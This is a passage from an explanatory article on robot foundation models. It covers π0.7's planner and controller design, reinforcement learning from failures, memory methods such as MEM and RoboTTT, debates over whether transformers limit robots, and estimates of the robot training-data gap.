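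Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry. They trained models with and without labels on the best 30, 50 and 80 percent of their folding recordings, and on all of them. The models with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, while those without could get worse. This is good evidence that the labels help models learn from worse recordings, though it comes from one task and from the company that built the model.

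The program can also strengthen the labels' effect while the robot runs. It computes one velocity with the labels and one without them, then adds a multiple of the difference to the first. If the velocity is 4 with the labels and 3 without them, and the multiplier is 1.3, the result is 4 + 1.3 × (4 − 3) = 5.3. This pushes the movement further in the direction that distinguishes good recordings from average ones.

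Subgoal images are useful because "pick up the cup" doesn't specify whether to hold it by the handle or the rim. A 14-billion-parameter world model generates a picture of how the scene should look at the end of the subtask, which makes it easier for the action expert to find movements that lead there from the present scene. π0.7 learned much faster with subgoal images, so the developers included them in only a quarter of the training examples. They also left out the other inputs at random, except for the control mode, so the model can work with whichever of them are available.

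This design still uses discrete tokens as a training aid. The large model learns to predict movements as FAST tokens, with the same kind of next-token error that RT-2 used, while the action expert learns by flow matching. The action expert uses the large model's internal vectors, but the action expert's error signal doesn't change the large model's parameters. *π*0.6* (2025) describes the same arrangement in an earlier model. One reason for this arrangement is that next-token training is comparatively stable.

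### A slow planner and a fast controller

In π0.7, the subtasks can come from a person who talks the robot through the job or from a planner, which is another transformer of the same design. The planner receives the camera images, the instruction and the list of earlier subtasks, and outputs the next subtask. For the cup, it might output "pick up the cup", then "move the cup over the sink", then "put down the cup".

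The two jobs need different speeds. The right subtask usually stays the same for several seconds, so the planner can afford to be slow. The grip on a slipping cup may need to change within a fraction of a second. The parts run in parallel, and the robot always uses the latest output of each:

| Part | Output | When | Transformer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The next subtask | Less often than the policy runs | Yes |
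| World model | Subgoal images | For each new subtask, or after 4 seconds | Mostly |
| Policy (π0.7 itself) | A block of 50 commands | Every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at 50 commands a second | Yes |
| Inverse kinematics | Joint angles for a given hand position | Only in hand-position mode | No |
| Motor controller | Signals to the motors | Throughout each block | No |

The world model takes 1.25 seconds to produce its images on four data-centre chips, and the arms keep moving during that time. The table lists it as "mostly" a transformer because it also uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores images and that developers usually build from convolutions.

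The last two parts do not learn at all. Inverse kinematics is a calculation that finds joint angles which would put the hand in a given place. The motor controller applies a short formula from classical engineering:

motor effort = K₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − K₂ × joint speed

An engineer sets the constants K₁ and K₂. If the elbow should be at 40 degrees but is at 38, the first term pushes it toward 40, and the second slows it down so that it doesn't overshoot. The controller can correct an arm that strays from its path in the middle of a block, even if a heavy cup pulls it down. But it cannot react to a cup that has moved, because its formula contains only joint angles.

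A planner can also learn a new task without anyone steering the robot's arms. In one Physical Intelligence experiment, a robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer only partly completed the task. It did much better when a person gave it instructions one step at a time. The developers then trained the planner on those instructions, and it could then give them itself. The policy still had to be capable of every step, so this method teaches new sequences of movements more readily than new movements.

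Splitting the work also creates a new kind of failure. If the gripper misses the handle but the planner still moves on to "move the cup over the sink", the policy may carry out that instruction perfectly with an empty gripper. Ye and colleagues similarly criticize systems built from separate modules because one module's error becomes the next one's input.

### Learning from mistakes after imitation

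Demonstrations seldom show what to do after a missed grasp, because skilled operators rarely miss and developers often discard the recordings in which they do. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri et al., 2026) argues that small errors compound in VLAs because of this reliance on successful examples. DAgger can add the missing corrections to the training data, but an expert has to provide them.

Reinforcement learning uses the robot's own attempts instead. After learning by imitation to move the cup, the robot tries the task many times and receives a reward of 1 whenever the cup ends up in the sink. Suppose the cup slips from its grip in 30 attempts. In 20 of them, the arm continues to the sink empty and the attempt fails. In the other 10, the gripper closes on the cup again because the robot's movements vary slightly between attempts, and 9 of these succeed. The average reward after a slip is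 therefore 9/30, or 0.3.

A common method compares each response with that average. The difference is the advantage:

advantage = reward from this response − average reward in this situation

The advantage of grasping again is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the advantage of carrying on is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. Training therefore makes the robot more likely to grasp again and less likely to carry on. The robot learns to recover from a slip without a demonstrator having to drop a cup and pick it up. These figures are invented, and real systems need a second network to estimate the average because no two slips are exactly alike.

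Physical Intelligence used a reinforcement learning method called Recap to train separate specialist versions of an earlier model to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement of a newer model, reports that the developers combined these skills in one model by adding recordings from the specialists' training to its data, with labels for speed and quality. π0.7 learned from these recordings by imitation and, by the company's own measurements, matched the specialists. A version trained without recordings of robots working on their own did worse, above all in the number of tasks it completed per hour.

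Zheng and colleagues use failures more directly. Their system has two action generators that share one vision-language model. One learns from successful attempts and the other from failed ones. At each denoising step, the program shifts the planned movement away from the failure generator's output. This method requires only a record of which attempts failed, not a reward for each movement.

All these methods require many attempts and some way to tell whether each one succeeded. A camera can show whether the cup is in the sink, but it's harder to judge whether a shirt is neatly folded or a counter is clean. Reinforcement learning also reinforces only what the robot tries. If the robot had never closed its gripper on the cup a second time, all 30 attempts would have earned a reward of 0, so every advantage would have been 0 and the robot would have learned nothing.

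## Whether the limits of robots lie in the architecture

Robots that run on transformers can fail for many reasons unrelated to the architecture. For example, a robot that never tries to pick up a dropped cup has a fault in its training, which a different kind of neural network would not fix. Anyone who says that transformers alone are enough, or not enough, for general-purpose robots therefore needs to say what "alone" excludes.

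### Four meanings of "transformers alone"

The claim may be about the architecture, meaning that every learned network in the system is a transformer, however its developers train it. π0.7 fits this description except for the part of its world model that compresses images.

The question of whether transformers alone can produce general-purpose robots may be about next-token training on text, images and movements written as text, rather than about the architecture. RT-2 was trained this way, but π0.7's action expert, which is also a transformer, was trained by flow matching.

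Some people take "transformers alone" to mean that a robot can learn all its physical skills from human demonstrations. π0.7 doesn't fit this description, since its data includes recordings of robots trained with reinforcement learning. Others mean that a single network can do everything, with no separate memory, planner or controller, but π0.7 has a planner and a motor controller as well as a policy.

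A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. An engineer might believe that a transformer can learn any skill a robot needs, but only through trial and error. Another might want to keep the transformer and add a written log, because it would otherwise have no record of what it did an hour ago. Only someone who rejects the claim about architecture has to believe that general-purpose robots will require a new kind of network.

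### The comparison with a bee

Marshall and Barron, in *Are transformers truly foundational for robotics?* (2025), doubt the architecture, and their main evidence is the honeybee. Its brain, about a cubic millimetre in volume, has fewer than a million neurons and, judging by the fruit fly, fewer than half a billion connections between them. Yet a bee can find its way over several kilometres, choose which flowers are worth visiting and tell other bees about them. It can fly without practice and learns to navigate around the hive after only about twenty minutes of flight there.

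Marshall and Barron attribute this to structure. One part of an insect's brain works out the animal's heading, partly from the pattern of polarized light in the sky, and another combines smells and sights. A transformer starts as a stack of nearly identical blocks and has to learn to develop specialized parts like these from enormous amounts of data. Marshall and Barron propose that engineers copy the circuits of real brains.

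The comparison between the bee's brain and language models with 8 to 405 billion parameters overstates the difference in size for robots. π0 has 3.3 billion parameters, about seven times the number of connections in the bee's brain, and RT-1 had only 35 million. These ratios are crude because a parameter is not equivalent to a connection between neurons, but they suggest that the bee's advantage comes from how well it uses its brain. That supports the argument about structure more than the one about computing power.

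The twenty minutes of practice are also misleading on their own because, as Marshall and Barron say, evolution "pre-trained" animal brains over hundreds of millions of years. They reply that engineers can skip this process and copy its result. Copying it would require neuroscientists to understand the circuits well enough to rebuild them. The circuits in the paper mostly serve navigation, perception and the choice between goals, so a household robot built with them would still need to learn to handle a fitted sheet.

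Marshall and Barron also argue that transformers pick actions by statistical association, without a model of how the world works. They say such systems will always "hallucinate", so people would have to supervise the robots or stay away from them. DreamZero weakens the claim that transformers lack a model of the world, because it is a transformer that predicts what the cameras will see as the robot moves. Marshall and Barron could call these predictions mere statistics too, but they would then need a test that separates statistics from a real model. The worry about errors is reasonable, though it applies to any controller that learns from data.

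Marshall is a founder of Opteran, which develops navigation software modelled on insect brains, and owns shares in it. Barron is an unpaid adviser to the company. Their conclusion is milder than their title, since they accept that transformers could handle language and other "higher" functions on top of a system modelled on animal brains.

### What a model should predict

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, wants robots to have explicit world models that predict abstract states. Marshall and Barron describe his 2022 proposal as a set of separate modules that all learn from data. They propose copying the brain's circuits directly instead.

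The argument for abstract states is that most of what a camera records doesn't matter. To predict the next second of video from a kitchen, a model has to guess every ripple in the sink, but the robot only needs to know whether the cup will be under the tap. LeCun's method uses an encoder E to turn the present scene x and a later scene y into vectors. A predictor P then learns to minimize

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

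where a is the robot's action. The encoder could cheat by giving every scene the same vector, which would make the error zero and the model useless. In practice, developers prevent this by computing E(y) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder that receives no error signal.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), from LeCun's group at Meta, put this method into practice. Its encoder and predictor are both transformers. The version that predicts the effects of a robot arm's movements is also a transformer, trained on about 62 hours of robot recordings. To choose a movement, a program tests many candidates in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the vector of a goal image.

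LeCun therefore disagrees with the makers of language models about what to train a network to predict and whether planning needs its own procedure. Robots might not need a new architecture even if he is right on both points.

His view of prediction is also open to doubt. DreamZero generates video and still controls a robot, and its developers could start from an existing video generator. An abstract state may leave out something that turns out to matter, such as a film of soap that makes the cup slippery. To settle the question, someone would have to train both kinds of model on the same recordings and compare them on the same robot.

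### Replacing the artificial neuron

Brooks looks at a smaller component, the artificial neuron, and calls it extraordinarily primitive compared with what neuroscience has since learned about real neurons. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a threshold, and squashes the total into a fixed range. With inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and a threshold of −0.3, the total is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3.

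His forecast that there will be rival designs but no clear winner by 2036 rests on how much memory large models need, as well as the cost of training them. He says the weights of a large language model fill more than a terabyte, far too much for a robot's onboard computer. He expects researchers to look for new kinds of neurons and new ways to connect and train neurons.

Memory is a much less serious problem for today's robot models. At two bytes per parameter, π0.7's 4.9 billion parameters take up about 10 gigabytes and fit on a good consumer graphics card. Simple parts can also form capable machines, as transistors do, so a network's limits can't be inferred from the crudeness of its neurons. Convolutional and recurrent networks use the same basic neuron, so this doubt applies to nearly all of deep learning.

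One candidate is the spiking neural network, whose units exchange brief pulses as biological neurons do. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, a 2025 survey, describes these networks as much less mature than transformers for controlling robot hands and arms. One of the systems it lists combines spiking units with a transformer.

### What a transformer can compute before it answers

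The architecture has a mathematical limit. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it outputs a token. Suppose a ball is under one of five identical cups and someone keeps rearranging the cups. Each rearrangement acts on the result of the previous one, so tracking the ball through a long series seems to require many operations in sequence.

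William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer that answers immediately and has realistic limits on its numerical precision can solve only problems that a very shallow, highly parallel circuit can solve. Most computer scientists believe that such circuits cannot follow an unlimited number of rearrangements, though nobody has proved it.

Step-by-step reasoning removes much of this limit. If the model writes down where the ball is after each rearrangement, that note becomes part of its input, so it can work out the next position from the last one and a single rearrangement. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a few written steps add little. But if the number of steps can grow as a polynomial of the input's length, such as its square, a transformer can in principle solve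 every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. They proved that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

A robot may not have time to write notes. A glass that falls from a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor in √(2 × 0.9/9.8) ≈ 0.43 seconds. A model that writes 40 tokens a second can write only 17 in that time. But catching a glass takes a fast reaction and very little reasoning. Many household tasks also leave a visible record, so a robot that can see which plates are clean doesn't have to work that out from everything it has done.

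The best-known alternative to the transformer would not help with the cups. Mamba is a state-space model, a network that reads its input in order and keeps a running summary h:

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the newest input, Aᵢ determines how much of the old summary to keep, and Bᵢ determines how much of the new input to add. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that Mamba has essentially the same limit as a transformer, because its updates are simple enough to compute in parallel. The older LSTM can follow the cups in principle. Nobody has shown that this limit causes any of the failures seen in household robots.

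### Memory and the cost of long inputs

A transformer uses information from earlier runs only if its input includes it, and long inputs take a lot of computation. If each camera image has n patches and the robot keeps K images, attention among all the patches requires (nK)² comparisons. With 1,000 patches per image and 18 images, that is 324 million comparisons in every layer. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that feeding past images directly into a model from Physical Intelligence soon made it too slow to control a robot.

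Their solution has two parts. For recent events, the image encoder compares patches within each image and, in every fourth layer, also compares each patch with the same patch in earlier images. The number of comparisons in such a layer drops to

Kn² + nK²

which is about 18 million in the example, or an eighteenth as many. The policy receives only the vectors for the newest image, which by then contain information from the older ones. This memory can cover up to 54 seconds.

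The planner keeps a written summary of anything older and revises it as the robot works. To create training examples, the developers had a language model summarize earlier subtasks and drop whatever the robot would no longer need. For example, the model might leave out the colours of three bowls but include which cupboard they went into.

With both kinds of memory, robots did tasks that required remembering up to 15 minutes of work, such as cleaning a kitchen or collecting the ingredients and pans for a recipe. Removing either kind made the results clearly worse. Without the recent images, a robot sometimes kept washing the same plate indefinitely. Replacing the summary with a plain list of all past instructions also made the results much worse. A struggling robot may receive "pick up bowl" five times in a row, which produces a list unlike any in the training data because human demonstrators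 seldom have to repeat a step. The developers made only ten attempts per task or recipe with each version, but the differences were consistent enough that they are probably real.

*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar design from another group and reports that robots with a written memory skipped fewer steps. These results are evidence against the claim that a single network needs no separate memory, but not against transformers, since transformers both write and read the summaries.

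Fifteen minutes is still much shorter than a working day. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, notes that people do physical jobs that take hours, such as rebuilding an engine, while the most impressive robot demonstrations involve tasks that take people a few minutes. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told the newsletter that robot companies should build skills lasting five to ten minutes and leave long-term planning to general AI companies. Understanding AI questions whether the two can be cleanly separated, because people change their plans based on what they find as they work. For example, someone who takes down a shelf and finds damp behind it may have to rethink the whole job.

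*RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) stores the history inside the network instead. It adds a small network to each layer of the part of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 that produces movements. At every moment while the robot works, the program adjusts the small network's parameters, called fast weights, so that the network's output for the current key comes closer to the current value.

Suppose this network multiplies its input by one weight, w, which starts at 0, and has to learn to turn the key 1 into the value 2. The squared error is (w − 2)², and its gradient is 2(w − 2), which is −4 when w is 0. With a learning rate of 0.25, w rises to 1. If the same key and value come up again, w rises to 1.5. A later query of 1 gives 1.5, an imperfect memory of the value 2.

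Each step takes the same amount of computation however long the history is. Jiang and his co-authors trained on sequences of up to 8,000 moments, which is a little over four minutes at 30 moments per second. An eight-hour shift would contain 864,000 moments. Average task completion rose from 43.9 percent with training histories of 1,000 moments to 71.5 percent with 8,000, but no one knows how far that improvement continues.

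Adding past images doesn't always help. When the researchers gave the original model one past image, its score for assembling a toy car fell from 57 to 39.5 percent. They suggest it had learned accidental links between past images and the right movement. But on a task with electrical circuits, the same change raised the number of complete successes from 3 to 8 out of 20.

### Learning on the job

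Remembering earlier work and getting better at a job are separate problems for robots, and several companies now claim progress on the second without retraining. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* (August 2026) describes a model that watches one video of a task and then does the task, with no change to its weights. In one test, the robot was potting a plant within 11 minutes of staff starting to record a person doing it. Other new tasks included making pancakes and pour-over coffee, and some took up to ten minutes.

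S1 succeeded at 66 percent of the steps in tasks that its training data did not include. People stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt every step, so this percentage doesn't measure how many tasks it completed by itself. If a task had ten steps, each with an independent 66 percent chance of success, the robot would complete it without help or second attempts about 1.6 percent of the time (0.66¹⁰). Skild says S1 often tries again after a mistake, so its actual rate of completing tasks without help may be much higher, but the company doesn't give one.

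Skild also trained a version that received written instructions instead of a video, which succeeded at 9 percent of the steps. Both versions had the same training data and computation, and the same network except for the part that processes the prompt. The low score therefore came mostly from how the developers specified the task, not from a limit of the network. Skild ran these tests itself and does not say whether S1 is a transformer, but the results show that a failure of training or instruction can easily be mistaken for a failure of architecture.

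Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from the same month, reports a similar ability in a model not specifically trained for it. After a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, the model succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar. Ten training updates on five minutes of data per task raised the success rate to 83 percent and changed the weights by less than 0.15 percent.

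Changing the weights also gave better results at Skild. The version with written instructions needed about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match S1's performance after one video, but it reached 86 percent with 2,000. What a robot learns only from its input is also temporary. GEN-1.5 can hold 30 seconds of history, and RoboTTT resets its fast weights before each new attempt.

Continual learning means changing the weights permanently without losing old skills. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new skill damages an old one. If a robot spends a week learning to fold towels, the training may change weights the robot also uses to hold cups, and it may start dropping cups. McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989, after small networks forgot one set of sums while learning another. Those networks predated the transformer by 28 years, so the problem did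 not originate with attention.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old recordings into the training data, but they have to store those recordings and keep retraining. In *LIBERO* (2023), which introduced simulated tasks for studying the problem, Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that training on one task after another prepared a robot for new tasks better than the special methods they tried. Torne and colleagues leave learning over weeks, months or years to future work. A way to learn over such long periods is probably the best candidate for a missing discovery in this part of robotics, but it could be a training method for transformers.

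### Experiments that change the network

To show that the architecture is the limit, an experiment has to replace the transformer and keep everything else the same. Mohsen, Elkaffash and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA*, came close to this with SmolVLA, a small VLA. Its action expert has eight layers that relate the commands in a block to one another. The researchers replaced attention with Mamba in those layers, trained both versions three times on the same 1,693 demonstrations and tested them on 40 LIBERO tasks:

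| Commands executed before looking again | Success with attention | Success with Mamba | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 76.2% | 0.3 points (−3.0 to 3.6) |
| 25 | 71.0% | 74.7% | 3.7 points (0.0 to 7.3) |
| 50 | 53.9% | 61.8% | 7.8 points (3.0 to 12.6) |

The choice of network made no measurable difference when the robot received a new image after every command. Mamba did better when the robot had to execute many commands without new images, so it seems to be better at planning the later commands in a block. This advantage does not explain why both versions still failed about a quarter of the time under the best conditions.

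The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of Mamba, because the action expert that used it was 24 percent smaller. (The abstract applies that figure to the whole model, but the calculation leaves out the part that processes images and words.) A smaller network may have been less likely to memorize so few demonstrations. All the layers that connect movements to images and words still used attention.

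*X-IL* (Jia, Donat and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers, Mamba and xLSTM, a modern version of the LSTM, at matched sizes in two sets of simulated tasks. It concludes that the newer networks may be strong alternatives to transformers. It also cites earlier work in which Mamba did better than transformers when there was little data, an advantage that might disappear with more data. *RoboDreamer* (2026) reports that Mamba was better than a transformer of nearly the same size at making a simulated humanoid follow recorded human movements, but their tracking scores differed by only 2 to 4 percent.

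Jiang and colleagues found the largest difference when they tested real robots on three assembly tasks. GR00T N1.7, which uses only the current observation, completed 42 percent of the work on average. With a simpler kind of recurrent memory called Gated DeltaNet, it completed 56 percent, and with fast weights 79 percent. The longest task had ten stages and took about five minutes. Only the version with fast weights finished it, in 2 of 10 attempts.

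These results show that memory matters and that some forms work much better than others. The results don't show that a transformer with the same memory would fail, because the researchers did not test one that used attention over the whole history. They say such a model would become too slow on a real robot as the history grew. That is a drawback of the architecture, but faster chips or better compression could reduce it. RoboTTT also keeps its attention layers, so it adds to the transformer rather than replacing it.

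None of these experiments shows that the architecture is what keeps robots from being general-purpose. The best evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that attention over everything a robot has seen takes a lot of computation as a form of memory, and that robots work better with another form alongside it. To test whether the architecture is the limit, researchers would have to train a transformer and a rival architecture at several sizes, with the same recordings and the same length of history, and test both in unfamiliar homes. If the transformer stopped improving with size while the rival kept improving, the architecture would be the likely cause. Small experiments may not reveal this difference, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM appears to have grown with scale.

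## Whether more data would be enough

If the architecture isn't what holds robots back, a lack of training data may be. Language models improved greatly as developers trained them on more text, but nobody has a comparable stock of recordings of physical work. According to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* (2026), most roboticists expect that general-purpose robots will need something like an internet-scale database of everyday tasks. On this view, robots would improve greatly with enough data, as language models did.

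More data would be enough only if the missing data can be obtained, robots keep improving as they get more of it, and the recordings contain the information a robot needs.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the shortage of robot training data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data contained about one year of recordings, which many people and robots working at once had collected in less than a year. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to get as much data as ChatGPT.

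The reading time is easy to reproduce. Suppose a person reads 250 words a minute without ever stopping, and a token is three quarters of a word, which makes 333 tokens a minute. The biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*. For 20 trillion tokens,

20 trillion / 333 ≈ 60 billion minutes ≈ 1 billion hours ≈ 114,000 years

Goldberg's calculation assumes that data collection never speeds up. It also assumes that a robot needs as many hours of experience as a person would need to read a chatbot's training data, and it counts only recordings that include a robot's own movements.

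Data collection has sped up enormously. Physical Intelligence gathered about 10,000 hours in a year to train π0, according to It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, which is close to Goldberg's one year. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* describes a collection of half a million hours. On August 31, 2026, the Shanghai startup Maniformer announced that it had passed a million hours, according to Gasgoo's *Maniformer's 20,000th MEgo Device Rolls Off Production Line* (2026). NVIDIA also has a million hours and published a tenth of them in November, according to O'Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026).

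| Collection | Hours | Years, played without a break | Share of 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K, the largest open set of robot demonstrations in September 2026 | 3,500 | 0.4 | 0.0004% |
| Physical Intelligence, for π0 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 0.001% |
| Generalist AI | 500,000 | 57 | 0.06% |
| Maniformer | 1,000,000 | 114 | 0.11% |

Maniformer would need about 880 times as much data to close the gap, or nearly ten doublings, which would take about ten years if its collection doubled annually. The company has delivered more than 20,000 wearable recording devices. If people wore each one for 2,000 hours a year, they would record 40 million hours annually and close the gap in 22 years. Maniformer's chief executive expects to reach 10 million hours and eventually 100 million, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's Maniformer Surpasses 1 Million Hours of Physical AI Data*. That is a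 sales forecast, but a gap of decades is much more plausible than one of 100,000 years.

Goldberg could object that these hours don't count, because people produced them without a robot. Some of the hours are also useless. In one university study with hand-held grippers, about 10 percent of the demonstrations were invalid, partly because the device can lose track of its position near blank surfaces. Potter believes that only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful, but gives no figure. If developers had to discard four fifths of all hours, they would need five times as many, which would take a little over two more years if the hours doubled every year.

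The amount of data needed is even less certain than the rate of collection. GPT-3 learned from only about 300 billion tokens. At the same reading speed, that is 1,700 years, or 15 million hours, and Maniformer already has a fifteenth as many hours. Robot policies also start from models that have learned from the web, so they don't need robot data to recognize a cup. But an hour of reading can cover many subjects, while an hour of teleoperation may consist of folding the same towel repeatedly. Nobody knows how many hours of teleoperation are equivalent to an hour of reading.

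### Places matter more than hours

The university study shows why hours are a poor measure of data. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations separately. They recorded people pouring water into a mug and positioning a computer mouse on its pad, in up to 32 places with a different bottle or mouse in each. They trained policies on subsets of the recordings and tested them in eight new places with new objects. Testers scored each step of a task, and the maximum total was 1.

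The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law,

1 − S = β/N^α

where S is the score, N is the number of places (each with its own object), and α and β are constants from the fit. With 32 places, the score for the mouse task was 0.93. The fitted law predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, though the researchers didn't test this. Together these figures imply an α of about 0.53, so doubling the number of places removes roughly 30 percent of the shortfall. A score of 0.999 would take another eighty times as many places, or about 95,000.

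More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping; with 32 places, the results levelled off at about 50 per place. A million hours of data from one warehouse could therefore be less useful to a household robot than a few thousand hours from many homes.

To check their recipe, the researchers had four people spend one afternoon recording two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Success rates in new places ranged from 85 to 92.5 percent across the four tasks. At that pace, the same people could record a thousand tasks in 500 afternoons, but most chores are harder than unplugging a charger, and a robot that drops one plate in ten is no use in a kitchen. Each policy learned only one task, so the study can't show how much data a robot needs to do a task that nobody has recorded.

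### What the larger studies measured

Larger studies train one model on many tasks. In *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a team led by NVIDIA trained VLAs on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video, with software estimating the movements of the people's hands. They then trained each model on a small number of teleoperated demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. With more video, the average score on a real robot rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The score gives partial credit, so 0.71 does not mean the robot succeeded 71 percent of the time.

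The researchers also measured how well each model predicted human movements in new videos. They fitted the squared error L with

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

where D is the number of hours of video. The printed formula can't be right, because at 20,000 hours it gives about −0.006, and a squared error is never negative. It makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, which gives 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. Even then, the line reaches zero at about 3 million hours, give or take a lot for rounding. The error must start falling more slowly before that, so nobody can extend this line to the billion or so hours in Goldberg's comparison.

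Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, has more than 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes an experiment that used about 20,000 of those hours to study the effect of data. Researchers trained models on different shares of the 20,000 hours, then trained all the models further, mostly on recordings of robots. They tested the models in new places with new objects, on four tasks that were in the later training data, such as packing a bag and putting away shoes. The model trained without gripper data succeeded 26 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the model trained on an eighth of the 20,000 hours and 75 percent for the model trained on all of them. The last doubling added 6 points. If every further doubling did the same, which is optimistic, the model would reach 99 percent with about 320,000 hours. Several companies have that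 much data, but the forecast applies only to these four tasks, which the robot has practised.

Generalist AI makes the strongest claims. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of data, the company declares that data no longer limits robotics. The supporting curve measures how well the model predicts the next action, not how many tasks a robot completes. According to *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (Hernández Dalas, 2026), the company claims that GEN-1 completes tasks with an average success rate of 99 percent, compared with 64 percent for earlier models. Each result took about one hour of robot data. But Generalist both enlarged the dataset and redesigned the model, so the improvement can't be credited to data alone. The company also says that GEN-1 does not solve all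 tasks.

| Study | Data compared | Prediction error | Result on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1 to 32 places | Often a poor guide to performance | 85 to 92.5% success on four tasks, with 32 places |
| *EgoScale* | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video | Falls steadily | Completion score from 0.30 to 0.71 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | 0 to 20,000 hours from grippers | Falls | Success from 26 to 75% |
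| GEN-0 (company result) | Up to 270,000 hours | Falls predictably | Not part of the curve |

Two more studies support the pattern. *Motus2* (2026) found that prediction error fell steadily between 2,000 and 20,000 hours of video from paired cameras, which also record depth. *λ0* (2026), a study of humanoids that walk and handle objects, found a similar decline for human recordings.

Researchers disagree about whether a lower prediction error makes a better robot. Lin and colleagues found that it often doesn't, while *EgoScale* found that robots performed better as the error fell. Both could be right. A policy that carries a cup to the left of the tap gets a large error if the demonstrator went right, although either path works. Such differences may average out when researchers compare models that differ only in the amount of data, as in *EgoScale*. But the error also weights every moment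 equally, and a robot can follow a person's movements closely for ten seconds and still drop the cup in the last half-second. Results on real robots are therefore much better evidence, but so far they come from a handful of tasks.

### Where the data comes from

The cheapest data to collect is usually the least like what a robot experiences:

| Source | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Records the robot's own movements | Each hour needs a robot and an operator |
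| Hand-held grippers | Record exact gripper movements without a robot | Limited to what a simple gripper can do |
| First-person video | Cheap, and covers ordinary work in ordinary places | Shows human hands, and no forces |
| Simulation | Almost unlimited, and nothing breaks | Models friction and soft materials poorly |
| Robots already at work | Real tasks, with real failures | Requires robots that are already useful |

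Teleoperation produces the data that most closely matches the robot, but operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate tasks hard to demonstrate. People can also collect data without a robot, using grippers and cameras. In May 2026, a startup called Shift offered to clean any New York apartment for free because it planned to sell recordings from cameras its cleaners wore under the brims of their caps.

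Recordings of people still need some robot data alongside them. *EgoScale* found that a model could learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, with an 88 percent success rate, but only after it had also trained on about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar table-top tasks. The model failed without either the video or the matched recordings. If this holds more widely, cheap human data can replace most robot data but not all of it.

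Simulation works very well for walking. The robotics company Figure says it generated years of simulated practice in a few hours, and that the resulting controller worked on a real robot. Handling objects is harder, because a robot that starts with random movements may never hammer in a nail and so never earn a reward. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot took 50 hours to learn hammering when researchers rewarded each stage of the task, but about six hours when they also gave it 25 human demonstrations. The simulator still didn't model friction perfectly. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

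Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to overcome such errors by varying the training data. They generated 5,704 hours of simulated work in 94,200 scenes, and a real robot trained on this data could put an apple on a plate. They left out cloth, rope, food and tasks such as fitting a peg into a hole, because simulators can't yet reproduce these accurately enough.

Goldberg's own solution is to gather data from robots while they do useful work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has machines that sort packages, and a person helps when they drop one, which happens a few times an hour. Over four years, the machines sorted more than 100 million packages and gathered 22 years of data (about 193,000 hours), nearly all of it about packages. Goldberg hopes that companies can move from each skill to a neighbouring one, as Ambi did from sorting packages to stacking them. He recommends combining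 learned policies with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to sell before they are general.

A household robot must be useful before anyone will let it practise in their home. It Can Think's *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* points out that the robot must also handle many distinct problems that are each fairly common, and it may need a lot of data for each one. A robot that sorts a million packages collects no examples of jammed dishwasher drawers.

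### Brooks's objection about touch

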